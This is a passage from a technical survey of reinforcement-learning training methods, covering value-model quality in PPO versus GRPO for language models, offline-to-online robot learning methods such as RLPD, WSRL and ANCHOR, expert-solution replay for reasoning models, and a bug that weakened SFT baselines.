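EV = 1 − Var(R − V) / Var(R)

Suppose four responses earn rewards of 0, 0, 1 and 1. If the value model predicts 0.2, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.8, its explained variance (EV) is 1 − 0.04 / 0.25 = 0.84. If it predicts 0.8, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2 instead, EV is −1.56. When EV is below zero, subtracting the value model's predictions makes the advantages noisier than subtracting a constant would.

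In *EVPO*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether the critic's quality affects the policy. They added random noise to a fully trained critic in FrozenLake, a small grid game that a 3-billion-parameter language model played over several turns. The more noise they added, the worse the model performed. In FrozenLake and the puzzle game Sokoban, first training the critic alone for 200 steps made later learning faster and more stable. Because these experiments changed the critic directly, they are good evidence that its quality affects the policy.

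However, explained variance doesn't change if the value model adds 0.5 to every prediction. With λ below 1, such an offset would still distort the choice between stopping and continuing, so a developer should also compare the average prediction with the average reward, ideally at several positions in the response.

Critics trained without warm-up can have very low explained variance (EV). *T1* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) used PPO to train a 122-billion-parameter model on long tasks in a Linux terminal. In an early run without critic warm-up, EV started at −33.6 and was negative for 30 of the 58 logged steps. The main run started from a critic already trained on other terminal tasks, and EV settled between 0.71 and 0.86. The two runs also used different tasks and rewards, so the warm-up may not account for the whole difference.

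A better critic doesn't always produce a better policy. In tests with a 27-billion-parameter model, Yang and colleagues raised the critic's learning rate from 10 to 20 times the policy's. The critic's explained variance rose from −39 to 0.11, but the reward stayed flat. They concluded that the reward function was limiting progress. When nearly every attempt at a hard task earns zero, a critic can learn to predict zero accurately without helping the policy find a solution. They changed the reward to count how many of a task's tests the model passed, so that partial solutions earned some reward.

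### Do better critics beat GRPO?

Shan, Zhong and colleagues found almost no benefit from a standard pretrained value model in *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026). With an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, VC-PPO learned faster than GRPO at first, but their final averages on six mathematics benchmarks were 50.4 for VC-PPO and 50.2 for GRPO. The two also performed similarly in repeated runs.

They suspect that the standard design limits the critic because it has to produce a number in a single pass, without reasoning. When they trained such critics to predict the success of a fixed policy, models with 14 billion parameters were hardly more accurate than models with 0.6 billion. Given eight possible next passages, a standard critic identified the best one 20% of the time, compared with 12.5% for random guessing.

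Their alternative critic writes out its reasoning and then rates the chance of success from 0 to 10. Its prompt includes the policy's size and recent average reward. This critic chose correctly 33% of the time, and the policy trained with it scored 51.9. That is 1.7 points above GRPO, a modest gain for about 2.1 times the computation of ordinary PPO. *Start Classifying* (2026) keeps a single-pass critic but trains it by classification instead of regression.

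Shen and colleagues pretrain the value model on responses from policies of different strengths. A starting policy rarely produces long, correct responses, so a value model trained only on its output sees few of them. Of the starting policy's responses longer than 24,000 tokens, only 5% were correct, compared with 62% for a policy from late in training. As in robotics, the problem is the data's coverage, but here it affects how well the value model can judge what the policy will do later.

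The broader data made the critic more accurate early in online training and led to a better final policy. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of coverage, because the amount of data differed too. Much of the initial disadvantage of the critic trained on narrower data also disappeared as it continued to learn online.

With this recipe, a 35-billion-parameter model averaged 80.5 on seven benchmarks, compared with 76.4 for a modern version of GRPO. The average was 79.0 without using the critic to select problems of medium difficulty, so this selection accounted for about 1.5 points of the lead. At 397 billion parameters, the model trained with the critic scored 87.3 without this selection, compared with 85.1 for GRPO. These are the strongest results for a value model at large scale, but Shen and colleagues didn't systematically repeat the runs with different random seeds. Each training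 step took 27–40% longer than with GRPO.

### What GRPO gives up by having no critic

GRPO's baseline is the average reward of responses that the current model has just written, so it reflects the model's current ability. This estimate is noisy, especially in small groups, but GRPO has no value network that could carry over errors from an earlier stage or lag behind the policy as it changes. GRPO therefore needs no value calibration, and the collapse that Yuan and colleagues observed can't happen in the same way.

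GRPO also avoids training a critic, which in PPO is a second model as large as the policy. According to *Unlocking the Critic* (2026), recent reasoning and agent systems train without a value network.

A drawback of GRPO is that it gives every token in a response the same advantage. If a model reasons correctly for 2,000 tokens and then makes an arithmetic mistake, GRPO discourages the good reasoning as much as the mistake. This cancels out only over many other responses in which similar reasoning leads to a correct answer. A good value model's estimate would drop at the mistake.

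Groups are also inefficient for long tasks. With 512 attempts per step, PPO can use 512 different tasks, while GRPO with groups of eight can use only 64. GRPO also can't compute any advantages for a group until its slowest attempt has finished.

Yang and colleagues first tried GRPO on their terminal tasks. The model solved 51.7% of the test tasks after both 10 and 20 steps, up from 49.4% after SFT, while their full PPO run reached 64.0%. This comparison favours PPO because the GRPO run was short. In a better comparison by Pan and colleagues, PPO clearly beat GRPO on Sokoban, FrozenLake and an online shopping task, all of which take several turns, but GRPO was slightly ahead on mathematics, at 37.9% to 37.3%.

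A developer who trains on one response per prompt has no group average to use, so the critic's quality matters more. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces SAO, a method for this that relies on large-scale value pretraining and updates the value model more often than the policy. In Shen and colleagues' experiments at 35 billion parameters, their critic worked as well with single responses as with groups. Two methods that used neither a critic nor groups improved at first and then got worse.

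### Switching from groups to a critic

A developer can also start with group averages and use the critic once it is accurate enough. Pan and colleagues compute the critic's explained variance for every batch, then use the critic if the explained variance is positive and the average reward otherwise. This method beat PPO and GRPO on all four of their tasks. On Sokoban, it succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 31% for PPO and 16% for GRPO.

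Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Li²SAO*, switch only once. They wanted to use SAO without its pretrained value model, which isn't public. In their first attempt, they trained a 4-billion-parameter model with a critic copied from the policy. After 10 steps of critic-only training, explained variance was about −3 on mathematics and −5 on mathematics with a Python tool. It reached zero at about step 30 on the first task and step 36 on the second.

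The improved method begins with groups of eight responses. The policy learns from GRPO's advantages, while the critic learns to predict how far each response's reward will be above or below its group's average. If the average weren't subtracted, the critic could reduce its error just by recognizing which problems are easy, without learning to tell good responses from bad ones. Training switches to single responses and GAE once the critic passes two accuracy tests for 10 steps in a row, but only after at least 60 steps. If the critic hasn't passed by step 150, training switches anyway.

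| Task | Method | Score at step 100 | Score at step 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | GRPO | 35.1 | 63.6 |
| Mathematics | Cold critic | 25.2 | 61.9 |
| Mathematics | Groups, then critic | 42.5 | 67.0 |
| Mathematics with Python | GRPO | 51.4 | 61.8 |
| Mathematics with Python | Cold critic | 45.4 | 63.2 |
| Mathematics with Python | Groups, then critic | 52.2 | 64.6 |

Bai and colleagues attribute the early deficit to the cold critic. This explanation fits the runs with Python, where the model lagged from the start and caught up as the critic improved. It fits the runs without Python less well, because there the model began to fall behind GRPO only after about 50 steps, when explained variance was already positive. The researchers suggest that a single reward at the end of a written solution gives the critic little basis for assigning different values to the solution's tokens, whereas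 tool calls divide a response into steps that the critic can evaluate separately.

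## Collecting warm-up data and deciding whether to keep the old data

When online training starts, a developer has to decide what to do with the offline dataset. Keeping it in the training batches can stabilize the critic, but a large dataset is expensive to keep training on, and mediocre recordings can hold back a good policy. Robotics researchers use three main approaches:

| Approach | Policy and critic at the start | Old data in online batches | Example |
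|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Pretrained | Yes | Cal-QL |
| Warm-up | Pretrained | No | WSRL |
| Training from scratch with old data | Random | Yes | RLPD |

RLPD skips offline training but keeps the old data, while WSRL starts from the results of offline training and discards the data.

### Training from scratch with the old data

*Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (Ball, Smith and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a standard online algorithm could use old recordings without any offline training. Giving the recordings to unmodified SAC worked poorly. The paper's method, RLPD (reinforcement learning with prior data), starts from SAC with random weights and makes three changes.

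One way to keep using the old data is to draw half of every batch from it and half from the agent's own experience. Pooling all the data and sampling evenly is simpler, but the mix then depends on the size of the dataset. With a million old steps, the agent's first 10,000 steps make up only 1% of a batch. With 5,000 steps of demonstrations, the old data makes up only 5% of a batch once the agent has collected 95,000 steps of its own. Ball and colleagues saw problems in both situations. When the pool was full of mediocre walking data, even sampling helped at first but limited later improvement. When the old data was a handful of expert demonstrations of pen-turning, drawing half of each batch from them kept more rewarded steps in the batch than even sampling did, and the agent explored better.

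The second change limits how far the critic can overestimate unfamiliar actions. RLPD adds *layer normalization*, which rescales the signals inside the network to a standard size. The critic's output is a weighted sum of the final signals h, with weights w. If normalization keeps the length of h at 1 or less, then

|Q(s, a)| ≤ ‖w‖

If the weights have length 2, for example, no action can have a value above 2, however little it resembles the data. Unlike CQL, layer normalization doesn't push down the values of unfamiliar actions, so the agent is still free to try them. Ball and colleagues tested it on Adroit using only the 22 human demonstrations in the dataset. RLPD still beat earlier methods, but without layer normalization it made no progress on any task.

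The third change is to update the critic several times per online step, so that rewards in the old data reach the value estimates of earlier states faster. This can make a critic overfit, so RLPD uses an ensemble of ten critics.

Across 21 simulated tasks, RLPD matched or beat the best earlier method for each type of task, often after about 10,000 online steps. It effectively solved all six AntMaze tasks in less than a third of the steps earlier methods used. The exact share of old data made little difference. Using 25% old data slightly improved the final result on one walking dataset, but made learning slower and less consistent on tasks with sparse rewards.

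### Replacing the old data with a warm-up

Zhou and colleagues designed WSRL (warm-start reinforcement learning) in *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data*, where they had found that removing the old data sends the critic's values into a downward spiral. WSRL works as follows:

1. Train a policy and a critic offline, usually with Cal-QL.
2. Freeze the policy, let it act for 5,000 steps and store what happens. Neither the policy nor the critic trains during this time.
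3. Train both with ordinary SAC on the new data alone, without pessimism or any constraint towards the old data. Use ten critics, layer normalization and four updates per online step.

The frozen policy's warm-up data gives the critic a reasonable sample of the states the agent will visit online. An agent that trained from its first step would make its first 400 updates on at most 100 steps of experience. In a large AntMaze, warm-up kept the value estimates from falling far too low, and the critic's error on the old data stayed small even though the agent no longer trained on it.

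Zhou and colleagues compared methods on seven tasks without keeping the old data. IQL, CQL and Cal-QL failed completely. WSRL's performance also fell at first, but it recovered quickly and finished well above them. The closest competitor was a version of JSRL, in which the pretrained policy handles the beginning of each attempt before the learning policy takes over. This version of JSRL matched WSRL on Adroit but did much worse on AntMaze and FrankaKitchen.

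WSRL also learned as fast as or faster than methods that kept the old data when the researchers gave those methods the same ten critics and four updates per step. It usually finished above Cal-QL, and it outperformed RLPD.

Zhou and colleagues then changed one part of WSRL at a time:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| No warm-up | Worse or much more variable in three environments |
| 5,000 steps from the old dataset instead of new ones | Worse than the normal warm-up |
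| Cal-QL instead of SAC after the warm-up | Much slower learning |
| Random policy at the start | Much worse in FrankaKitchen |
| Random critic at the start | Slower in AntMaze, little difference in some other tasks |

In the second row, the same amount of old data was less useful than the warm-up data, so the warm-up does more than fill an empty buffer. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the pretrained critic helped most in AntMaze because its recordings cover more of the environment and so produce a better critic.

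They also tested WSRL on a real robot arm. Using two wrist cameras, the arm had to rotate a plastic block and insert its pegs into matching holes. The offline dataset contained about 17,000 steps from an earlier online training run, so its quality was mixed. The policy that Cal-QL learned from this data succeeded in 13 of 20 trials. After 11 minutes of warm-up and 7 minutes of online training, WSRL succeeded in all 20.

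The researchers gave the same data to SERL, a robot-learning system based on RLPD. After 50 minutes, it had failed all 20 of its trials, and the arm often stopped in unfamiliar positions. This result is good evidence that offline training can save time on a real robot. It is weaker evidence about the warm-up's effect, because SERL also lacked the pretrained policy and critic.

### Why the results conflict

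WSRL doesn't always beat RLPD. *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* compares them on two tasks. WSRL was far better in a large AntMaze, but RLPD was far better at moving a ball with the Adroit hand.

In that paper, Li, Ni and colleagues explain the difference by comparing the pretrained policy's average return before online training starts, J(π₀), with the average return of the recordings, J(D). They recommend methods that preserve the policy if its return is higher, and keeping the recordings in the training batches if theirs is higher. In the AntMaze task, only about 10% of the recordings reached the goal, while a Cal-QL policy reached it 25% of the time. Every recording of the ball task succeeded, but the Cal-QL policy succeeded only 1% of the time.

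They describe online training with this formula:

best score = J* + stability + plasticity

- J* is the larger of J(π₀) and J(D).
- Stability is the lowest score during training minus J*, so it is zero or negative.
- Plasticity is the best score minus the lowest.

Suppose the policy starts at 0.6 and the recordings average 0.4. If the score falls to 0.3 and then rises to 0.9, stability is −0.3 and plasticity is 0.6, and 0.6 − 0.3 + 0.6 = 0.9. The formula is always true because the lowest score and J* cancel out, so it can describe a run but not predict one. The prediction comes from the added assumption that protecting the stronger source will prevent the worst losses.

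To test that assumption, the researchers used 21 datasets from simulated walking, AntMaze, Adroit and FrankaKitchen. They trained policies offline on each dataset in three ways: Cal-QL, plain imitation, and ReBRAC, which penalizes actions that differ from the recorded ones. In each of the 63 resulting settings, they ran six online methods with ten random seeds, for 3,780 runs.

Two of the methods were designed to preserve the policy. One used a 5,000-step warm-up, and the other kept the offline algorithm's pessimism or constraint but trained only on new data. Two others relied on the recordings, filling half of every batch with old data. One of these kept the pretrained networks, and the other reset them to random weights. The researchers compared the better method from each of these pairs. The remaining two methods were plain online training and a method that combined old data with the offline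 algorithm's pessimism or constraint.

The table shows how many settings had each result, with the predicted result in bold. The researchers treated the policy and the recordings as comparable if their scores differed by less than about 0.05.

| Before online training | Preserving the policy won | No clear difference | Keeping the recordings won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superior regime: policy better (32 settings) | **24** | 6 | 2 |
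| Comparable regime: about equal (8) | 2 | **2** | 4 |
| Inferior regime: recordings better (23) | 1 | 3 | **19** |

The prediction was correct in 45 settings, nearly correct in 15, and the opposite of the result in 3. Always choosing to preserve the policy would have been correct in only 27, so the comparison is informative. Its predictions were poor when the two sources were about equal, although in six of those eight settings the average difference between the approaches was less than 0.1.

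The next table shows how far the best score during training was above or below J*, on a scale where 1 is roughly expert performance or complete success.

| Online method | Policy better: 50,000 steps | Policy better: 500,000 steps | Recordings better: 50,000 steps | Recordings better: 500,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain online training | 0.17 | 0.43 | −0.47 | −0.22 |
| Warm-up | 0.17 | 0.47 | −0.46 | −0.18 |
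| Offline algorithm on new data | 0.13 | 0.32 | −0.51 | −0.39 |
| Half old data | 0.16 | 0.42 | −0.40 | 0.02 |
| Half old data, networks reset | −0.03 | 0.40 | −0.42 | 0.10 |
| Half old data and offline algorithm | 0.13 | 0.27 | −0.37 | −0.17 |

When the policy was better than the recordings, keeping the old data scored only 0.05 lower than the warm-up after 500,000 steps. When the recordings were better, discarding them scored 0.20 lower than keeping them and 0.28 lower than resetting the networks. These are averages over very different tasks, but they suggest that a developer who is unsure should keep the data.

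Warm-up also helped less here than in Zhou and colleagues' experiments. In the settings where the policy was better, the lowest score averaged 0.39 below J* with warm-up and 0.40 below without it. Li, Ni and colleagues made one update per online step, whereas WSRL makes four. More frequent updates could make the quality of the first data matter more, which may explain some of the difference.

The choice also depends on how much time the developer has. Resetting the networks gave the best long-run result when the recordings were better, but it worked poorly for short runs with a good policy. Combining old data with the offline algorithm reduced the initial drop more than any other method, but it slowed later improvement.

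### What average return leaves out

Whether the recorded data or the policy trained on it performs better depends on the offline algorithm as well as the data. In one FrankaKitchen dataset, the recordings have an average score of 0.59. Cal-QL learned a policy that scored 0.76, so a developer using Cal-QL should preserve the policy. ReBRAC's policy scored only 0.13, so in that case the recordings are a stronger source than the policy.

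Average return doesn't show which situations the data covers. Two datasets can both average 0.5 even if one contains varied attempts from all over a maze and the other repeats two routes. A dataset with a low average can also contain a few excellent attempts, or pieces of attempts that the agent can stitch together. Li, Ni and colleagues acknowledge that coverage may matter and leave the question to future work.

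They did test other measures. In the 27 settings with sparse rewards, predictions based on average return were correct 78% of the time, compared with 65% for a measure of partial progress, such as distance to the goal. Across all 63 settings, predictions based on average return were correct 71% of the time, compared with 51% for those based on the critic's values. Of the predictions based on the critic's values, 30% were the opposite of the result. None of the alternatives measured coverage directly, so the tests don't show that coverage is unimportant.

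The number of correct predictions also depends on how large a difference counts as meaningful. With no margin, 46 of the 63 predictions were correct, but only 37 were correct with a margin of 0.1, because many more settings counted as comparable.

### Applying the idea to language models

Li, Ni and colleagues apply the same idea to post-training in *RL Fine-Tuning Is a Stability–Plasticity Problem*. They suggest that a strong language model often performs about as well as its SFT data or better. This would explain why developers usually discard that data before online training and try to preserve the model, for example with a KL penalty or small updates. When the model almost always fails on hard reasoning problems but an expert's solutions are correct, they expect replaying those solutions to help. Their experiments covered only simulated control, so their account of post-training is an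 interpretation of existing practice.

Zhao and colleagues make a related distinction between solutions from outside the model, which can make useful behaviour reachable for it, and training on its own responses, which often improves behaviour it can already produce.

Value pretraining for PPO is the closest match to WSRL's warm-up. Replaying old data is possible with language models but less straightforward than in robotics, because SAC can learn from steps recorded under any policy, while PPO and GRPO are designed for responses from roughly the current model.

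OpenAI used a form of replay to train InstructGPT in 2022. A variant called PPO-ptx mixed updates on pretraining text into PPO so that the model would lose less of its performance on standard language tasks, which the reward didn't measure. More recent methods instead replay expert solutions to the problems the model is training on.

### Adding an expert's solution to the group

The best-known of these methods is LUFFY, which Yan, Li and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance*. For each mathematics problem, it combines seven responses from the model with one correct solution from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model. It then computes advantages as in GRPO, but without rescaling them.

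If all seven of the model's responses are wrong, ordinary GRPO learns nothing from them. Adding the expert's solution raises the average reward to 1/8, so that solution gets an advantage of 0.875 and each wrong response gets −0.125. If six of the seven are right, the average is 7/8, so the expert's solution gets only 0.125, the same as each of the model's correct responses. LUFFY therefore imitates the expert most on problems that the model can't solve.

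The expert's solution still comes from a different policy. The usual correction multiplies each token's update by the ratio of the model's probability for that token to the expert's. Yan and colleagues set the expert's probability to 1, partly because the two models may divide text into tokens differently. Each token's weight is then the model's probability for it. A token with a probability of 0.9 gets 90 times as much weight as one at 0.01, so the model mostly reinforces what it would have written anyway. In their experiments, the model's responses quickly became less varied.

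To correct this, they replace p in the training objective with

f(p) = p / (p + 0.1)

The effective weight on a token's log-probability becomes 0.1 · p / (p + 0.1)², which is 0.09 for the token with probability 0.9 and 0.083 for the one with probability 0.01. The model now learns almost as strongly from the expert's unfamiliar steps as from the familiar ones.

Yan and colleagues reported that LUFFY, applied to a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math model, scored on average more than 6.4 points higher than earlier online methods on six mathematics benchmarks. With Llama-3.1-8B, which is weaker at mathematics, ordinary online training worked only on a simplified set of problems, while LUFFY worked across difficulty levels. This fits the regime prediction, because the expert's solutions helped where the model rarely succeeded on its own.

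Later methods use the solutions differently. ReLIFT alternates between online training and SFT on problems the model fails. SRFT uses both kinds of training in every batch. HPT uses SFT when all responses to a problem are wrong and GRPO otherwise, which resembles the regime rule applied to one problem at a time. Prefix-RFT gives the model the beginning of an expert's solution and lets it write the rest. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) also uses prefixes from a very different policy to train on hard problems. Like JSRL in robotics, the last two methods let the model practise later steps before it can reach them alone.

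### A software bug in the comparisons

Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026) found in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* that much of the apparent benefit of mixing came from two bugs in widely used training software that had weakened the SFT baselines.

The more serious bug was in DeepSpeed. When a batch is too large for the GPU, the software processes it in parts and adds up the gradients before updating the model. In one common configuration, only the gradients from the first part reached the optimizer. The other bug, in OpenRLHF, averaged the loss within each part and then averaged those results. A part with 100 tokens counted as much as one with 1,000, so each token in the shorter part had ten times the influence.

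Fixing both bugs raised the SFT model's average score from 48.3 to 54.0, and most of the improvement came from the first fix. Training for the mixed methods had used other software, so the DeepSpeed bug had lowered only the baselines' scores. SRFT's baseline had a different problem. Its learning rate was a tenth of that used in the other papers, and some of its other settings were also weaker.

Limozin and colleagues then fixed the bugs and ran the standard sequence, SFT followed by GRPO. The table shows the results on AIME 2024, a hard benchmark, and MATH-500, an easier one. For the mixed methods on Qwen, the table uses the scores from their original papers, which are higher than those Limozin and colleagues got when they reran LUFFY and ReLIFT.

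| Method | Qwen, AIME | Qwen, MATH-500 | Llama, AIME | Llama, MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected SFT alone | 33.6 | 90.0 | 7.0 | 68.4 |
| Corrected SFT, then GRPO | 40.4 | 92.0 | 16.5 | 78.6 |
| LUFFY | 29.4 | 87.6 | 0.8 | 34.6 |
| ReLIFT | 28.3 | 87.9 | 0.6 | 35.4 |
| SRFT | 35.3 | 89.8 | 1.9 | 40.1 |
| Prefix-RFT | 31.8 | 88.4 | 1.3 | 40.6 |
| HPT | 33.0 | 89.2 | 2.1 | 47.8 |

The standard sequence beat every mixed method on both benchmarks. With Qwen, its lead was larger on the hard benchmark, where expert solutions might have seemed most useful. It averaged 57.0 with Qwen on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 53.2 for SRFT, the best mixed method with a complete set of scores. With Llama, it averaged 43.7 on five benchmarks, compared with 21.5 for HPT. SRFT did better with Qwen outside mathematics, scoring 62.5 against 59.9.

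Extra computation doesn't explain the result, because a version with only 50 GRPO steps still averaged 55.6 with Qwen and used a little over half as much computation as LUFFY.

The starting rewards may explain this. After SFT, Llama solved about 60% of the training problems when GRPO began, so most groups probably contained both successes and failures. With LUFFY and ReLIFT, it started near zero and never exceeded 30% in 500 steps. Both approaches used the same expert solutions, but SFT trained the model on them before it began learning from its own attempts.

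### When SFT undoes online training

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) suggest that returning to SFT after some online training can also overwrite what the model learned online. They base this on a comparison in *Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners*, where SFT changed the model's weights much more than online training did in every layer.

The model trained online was also more sensitive to losing part of its weight changes. Randomly removing half of the changes after training lowered its average score from 35.5 to 29.9, but lowered the SFT model's only from 29.3 to 28.4. This suggests that many of SFT's changes are unnecessary, but it doesn't directly show that SFT erases particular skills.

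Their method, MIFO, provides a more direct test. Like ReLIFT, it alternates between the two kinds of training. During SFT it freezes the weights that changed most during online training, and it trains only on tokens where the model is uncertain. These are the results for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model:

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Alternating online training and SFT | 34.0 |
| With frozen weights | 38.4 |
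| With training on uncertain tokens only | 39.2 |
| With both | 40.0 |

The improvement from freezing supports the overwriting explanation. But both changes also limit how much SFT can change the model, so some of the improvement may come from less overfitting.

For the 7-billion-parameter model, Yuan, Chen and colleagues reported an average of 54.3 for MIFO and 49.3 for SFT followed by online training. That baseline follows the setup that Limozin and colleagues question. Limozin and colleagues' corrected version of the baseline averages 58.9 on the same six benchmarks, although different groups ran the tests. MIFO may still be a good way to alternate between SFT and online training, but these results don't show that alternating is better than doing SFT once first.

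Overwriting is also less of a concern in the standard order, because SFT comes first. Adding expert solutions during online training could bring the problem back, especially if the updates on those solutions are large.

### The missing test

The language-model results only partly fit the regime prediction. LUFFY's success with Llama fits, because the model was weak and the expert solutions were good. The success of SFT followed by GRPO is harder to interpret, because it shows that learning from the solutions first is better than mixing them in from the start, but not whether a developer should discard them after SFT.

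Applied literally, the regime rule would favor keeping the expert solutions. After SFT, the Qwen model solved a little over 80% of the training problems and Llama about 60%, while the expert solutions were all correct because Yan and colleagues had removed the wrong ones. Filtering any dataset this way raises its average to 100%, so the rule would favor replay for almost every reasoning model. Success on individual problems is probably a better guide than the average.

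A direct test would start three GRPO runs from the same properly trained SFT checkpoint. The first would use only the model's own responses, the second would add an expert solution to every group, and the third would add one only when all the model's responses were wrong. The test would compare results separately for problems that the checkpoint had never, sometimes or usually solved. If the regime idea carries over to language models, expert solutions should help most on the problems the checkpoint had never solved.

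Limozin and colleagues note that none of the mixed-method papers report training from such a checkpoint. The test would also need a run with more SFT on the same solutions before GRPO. Without that run, an improvement from replay might only mean that the original SFT stage was too short.

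## Anchoring the model to its starting policy and releasing it

A developer who has discarded the old data can still protect what the policy learned from it by limiting how far the policy changes. The usual method is KL anchoring, which penalizes the policy for moving away from its starting point. The formula is nearly the same for robots and language models, but roboticists and language-model developers mostly use it to address different problems, so they should release the anchor at different times.

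### What the penalty does

In the version that Cho and colleagues use for robots, the policy π maximizes

E_π[Q(s, a)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π₀ is a frozen copy of the starting policy, Q is the current critic, and β is the weight of the penalty. If the policy could take any form, the best solution in each state would be

π*(a|s) = π₀(a|s) · exp(Q(s, a) / β) / Z(s)

where Z(s) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each action keeps its old probability, multiplied by a factor that grows with its value. (DPO's loss comes from the same formula, with a reference model as π₀.)

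The earlier example of a mistaken switch shows what β does. The recorded action A returns 0.8, but the critic still estimates it at 0.1. Action B returns 0.3, which the critic already estimates correctly. The starting policy chooses A 90% of the time.

| Weight β | Chance of choosing A | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 90% | 0.75 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 55% | 0.57 |
| 0.05 | 14% | 0.37 |
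| 0 | 0% | 0.30 |

With β at 1, the critic has time to learn the true value of A before the policy stops choosing it. But the formula depends only on the critic's estimates, so the anchor limits the policy's change just as much when those estimates are correct. If A's true return were 0.1, the policy with β at 1 would still choose A 88% of the time.

For a language model, the score of the whole response usually takes the place of Q. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the common implementation, which adds the score at the end of the response and spreads the penalty over its tokens:

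penalty for a token = β · [log π(token) − log π₀(token)]

If training has raised a token's probability from 0.2 to 0.4, the penalty is 0.69β. According to Lambert, π₀ is usually the instruction-tuned model but can also be a checkpoint from earlier reinforcement learning.

### Anchoring a robot without its old data

Cho and colleagues first tried to prevent the early collapse by other means. On four tasks, they varied the number of critic updates per online step, the length of the warm-up and the strength of Cal-QL's pessimism. They also tried different batch sizes, learning rates, network sizes and lengths of offline training. Some settings helped on some tasks, but none reliably prevented the collapse.

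Penalizing changes to the critic, as mentioned earlier, didn't prevent a collapse either.

Their method, ANCHOR, restrains the policy instead. It starts from an agent trained with CQL and applies the KL penalty in the states that the agent meets online. The weight falls in a straight line to zero:

βₜ = β₀ · max(1 − t / T, 0)

With β₀ at 1 and T at 80,000, the anchor's weight falls to 0.5 after 40,000 steps and to zero after 80,000. As soon as online training begins, ANCHOR also reduces CQL's pessimism to a fifth of its offline strength in FrankaKitchen and to zero in AntMaze and Adroit.

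The main experiments covered six tasks, with 400,000 online steps and five random seeds each. No method kept the old data. The table shows average success rates. The early drop is the fall from the starting score to the lowest score in the first 100,000 steps.

| Method | Start | Early drop | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANCHOR | 0.457 | 0.117 | 0.957 |
| WSRL | 0.450 | 0.367 | 0.842 |
| PORL | 0.488 | 0.473 | 0.792 |
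| Cal-QL | 0.443 | 0.345 | 0.692 |
| CQL | 0.413 | 0.385 | 0.617 |
| IQL | 0.278 | 0.237 | 0.185 |

The difference was largest in FrankaKitchen. On one of its datasets, WSRL fell from 0.73 to about 0.05 before finishing at 0.93, while ANCHOR dropped by only 0.06 and finished at 1.00. But WSRL had a slightly smaller drop than ANCHOR in one large maze, and PORL finished higher than ANCHOR on the other kitchen dataset (0.88 versus 0.81). On Adroit's door task, every method fell to zero at some point.

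Cho and colleagues tuned ANCHOR separately for each environment but mostly ran the competing methods with published settings, which probably exaggerates ANCHOR's advantage. Tuning is unlikely to explain all of that advantage, because every combination of β₀ and T they tried on three tasks reduced the collapse.

A separate control gives the best evidence for the anchor itself. On one kitchen dataset, two groups of agents reduced CQL's pessimism on the same schedule, but only one group had the anchor. The early drop was 0.57 without it and 0.03 with it.

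### Why the anchor has to go

Cho and colleagues also compared ANCHOR's decaying anchor with a constant anchor and with no anchor on three tasks. Without an anchor, performance collapsed on all three. The constant anchor prevented much of the collapse but could limit the final score, especially where the starting policy was not already strong. The decaying anchor most consistently combined a small drop with a high final score.

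A related experiment gives a rough idea of the trade-off's size. Its agents did use old data, because the penalty pushed the policy to imitate recorded actions.

| Task | Imitation penalty | Early drop | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrankaKitchen | Constant | 0.22 | 0.57 |
| FrankaKitchen | Decaying to zero | 0.11 | 0.99 |
| Pen-turning | Constant | 0.07 | 0.93 |
| Pen-turning | Decaying to zero | 0.15 | 0.98 |

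On the pen-turning task, the constant penalty gave more protection early on but a lower final score. On the kitchen task, both its early protection and its final score were worse.

Cho and colleagues explain the benefit of anchoring by where the critic is accurate. A policy that stays close to π₀ should visit similar states, and if the critic was reliable in those states, it should remain fairly reliable. They prove that, under some assumptions, the critic's average error changes by at most a constant times √δ, where δ is the KL divergence between the two policies. Their bound on total regret shows the cost:

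regret ≤ T₁ · Δ + C · Σ √δₜ + regret after release

T₁ is the number of anchored rounds, and Δ is the gap between the best policy and the starting one. If the starting policy succeeds 30% of the time and the best policy always succeeds, each anchored round adds 0.7 to the bound. If the starting policy already succeeds 95% of the time, each round adds only 0.05, so a long anchored period adds little. The proof assumes a strict limit on divergence, which a penalty doesn't enforce, so the bound explains the design but doesn't guarantee that it will work.

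Experiments by Cho and colleagues fit this account. They started from checkpoints of different quality on two tasks, and the anchor clearly reduced the drop in performance only for the stronger checkpoints, which had more performance to lose.

The method failed, or had nothing to offer, in several other cases:

- On Adroit's ball-moving task, the starting policy almost never succeeded, so Cho and colleagues set the anchor to zero. Every method stayed near zero throughout.
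- In a larger and harder maze, they let the anchor decay over the full 400,000 steps. ANCHOR still finished below its starting score. A constant anchor with full pessimism gave higher scores during much of training but no significant improvement at the end. The agent needed to explore, and an anchor doesn't help with that.
- With IQL, anchoring reduced the initial drop but didn't improve the final score.
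- Some newer policies can't compute the probability of an action, so Cho and colleagues penalized the distance between old and new actions instead. In a maze for a simulated humanoid, this raised the final score from 0.25 to 0.92. On a puzzle task, it left the final score at 0.40 and made the early drop slightly larger.

### The disagreement about warm-up

Cho and colleagues conclude that warm-up doesn't reliably prevent collapse, whereas Zhou and colleagues, in *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data*, call it critical. Their results are more alike than their conclusions. Zhou and colleagues found that warm-up helps WSRL but doesn't prevent an initial drop in performance, from which WSRL recovers quickly. Cho and colleagues saw the same drop and recovery when they ran WSRL, but they count the drop as a failure.

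Zhou and colleagues want to avoid forgetting, so they accept a short dip in performance if the agent recovers. As evidence that WSRL doesn't forget, they show that its policy stays close to the starting one in the states it visits online, even while it changes elsewhere. Cho and colleagues, by contrast, have in mind robots and medical systems, where a brief period of bad decisions can do real harm.

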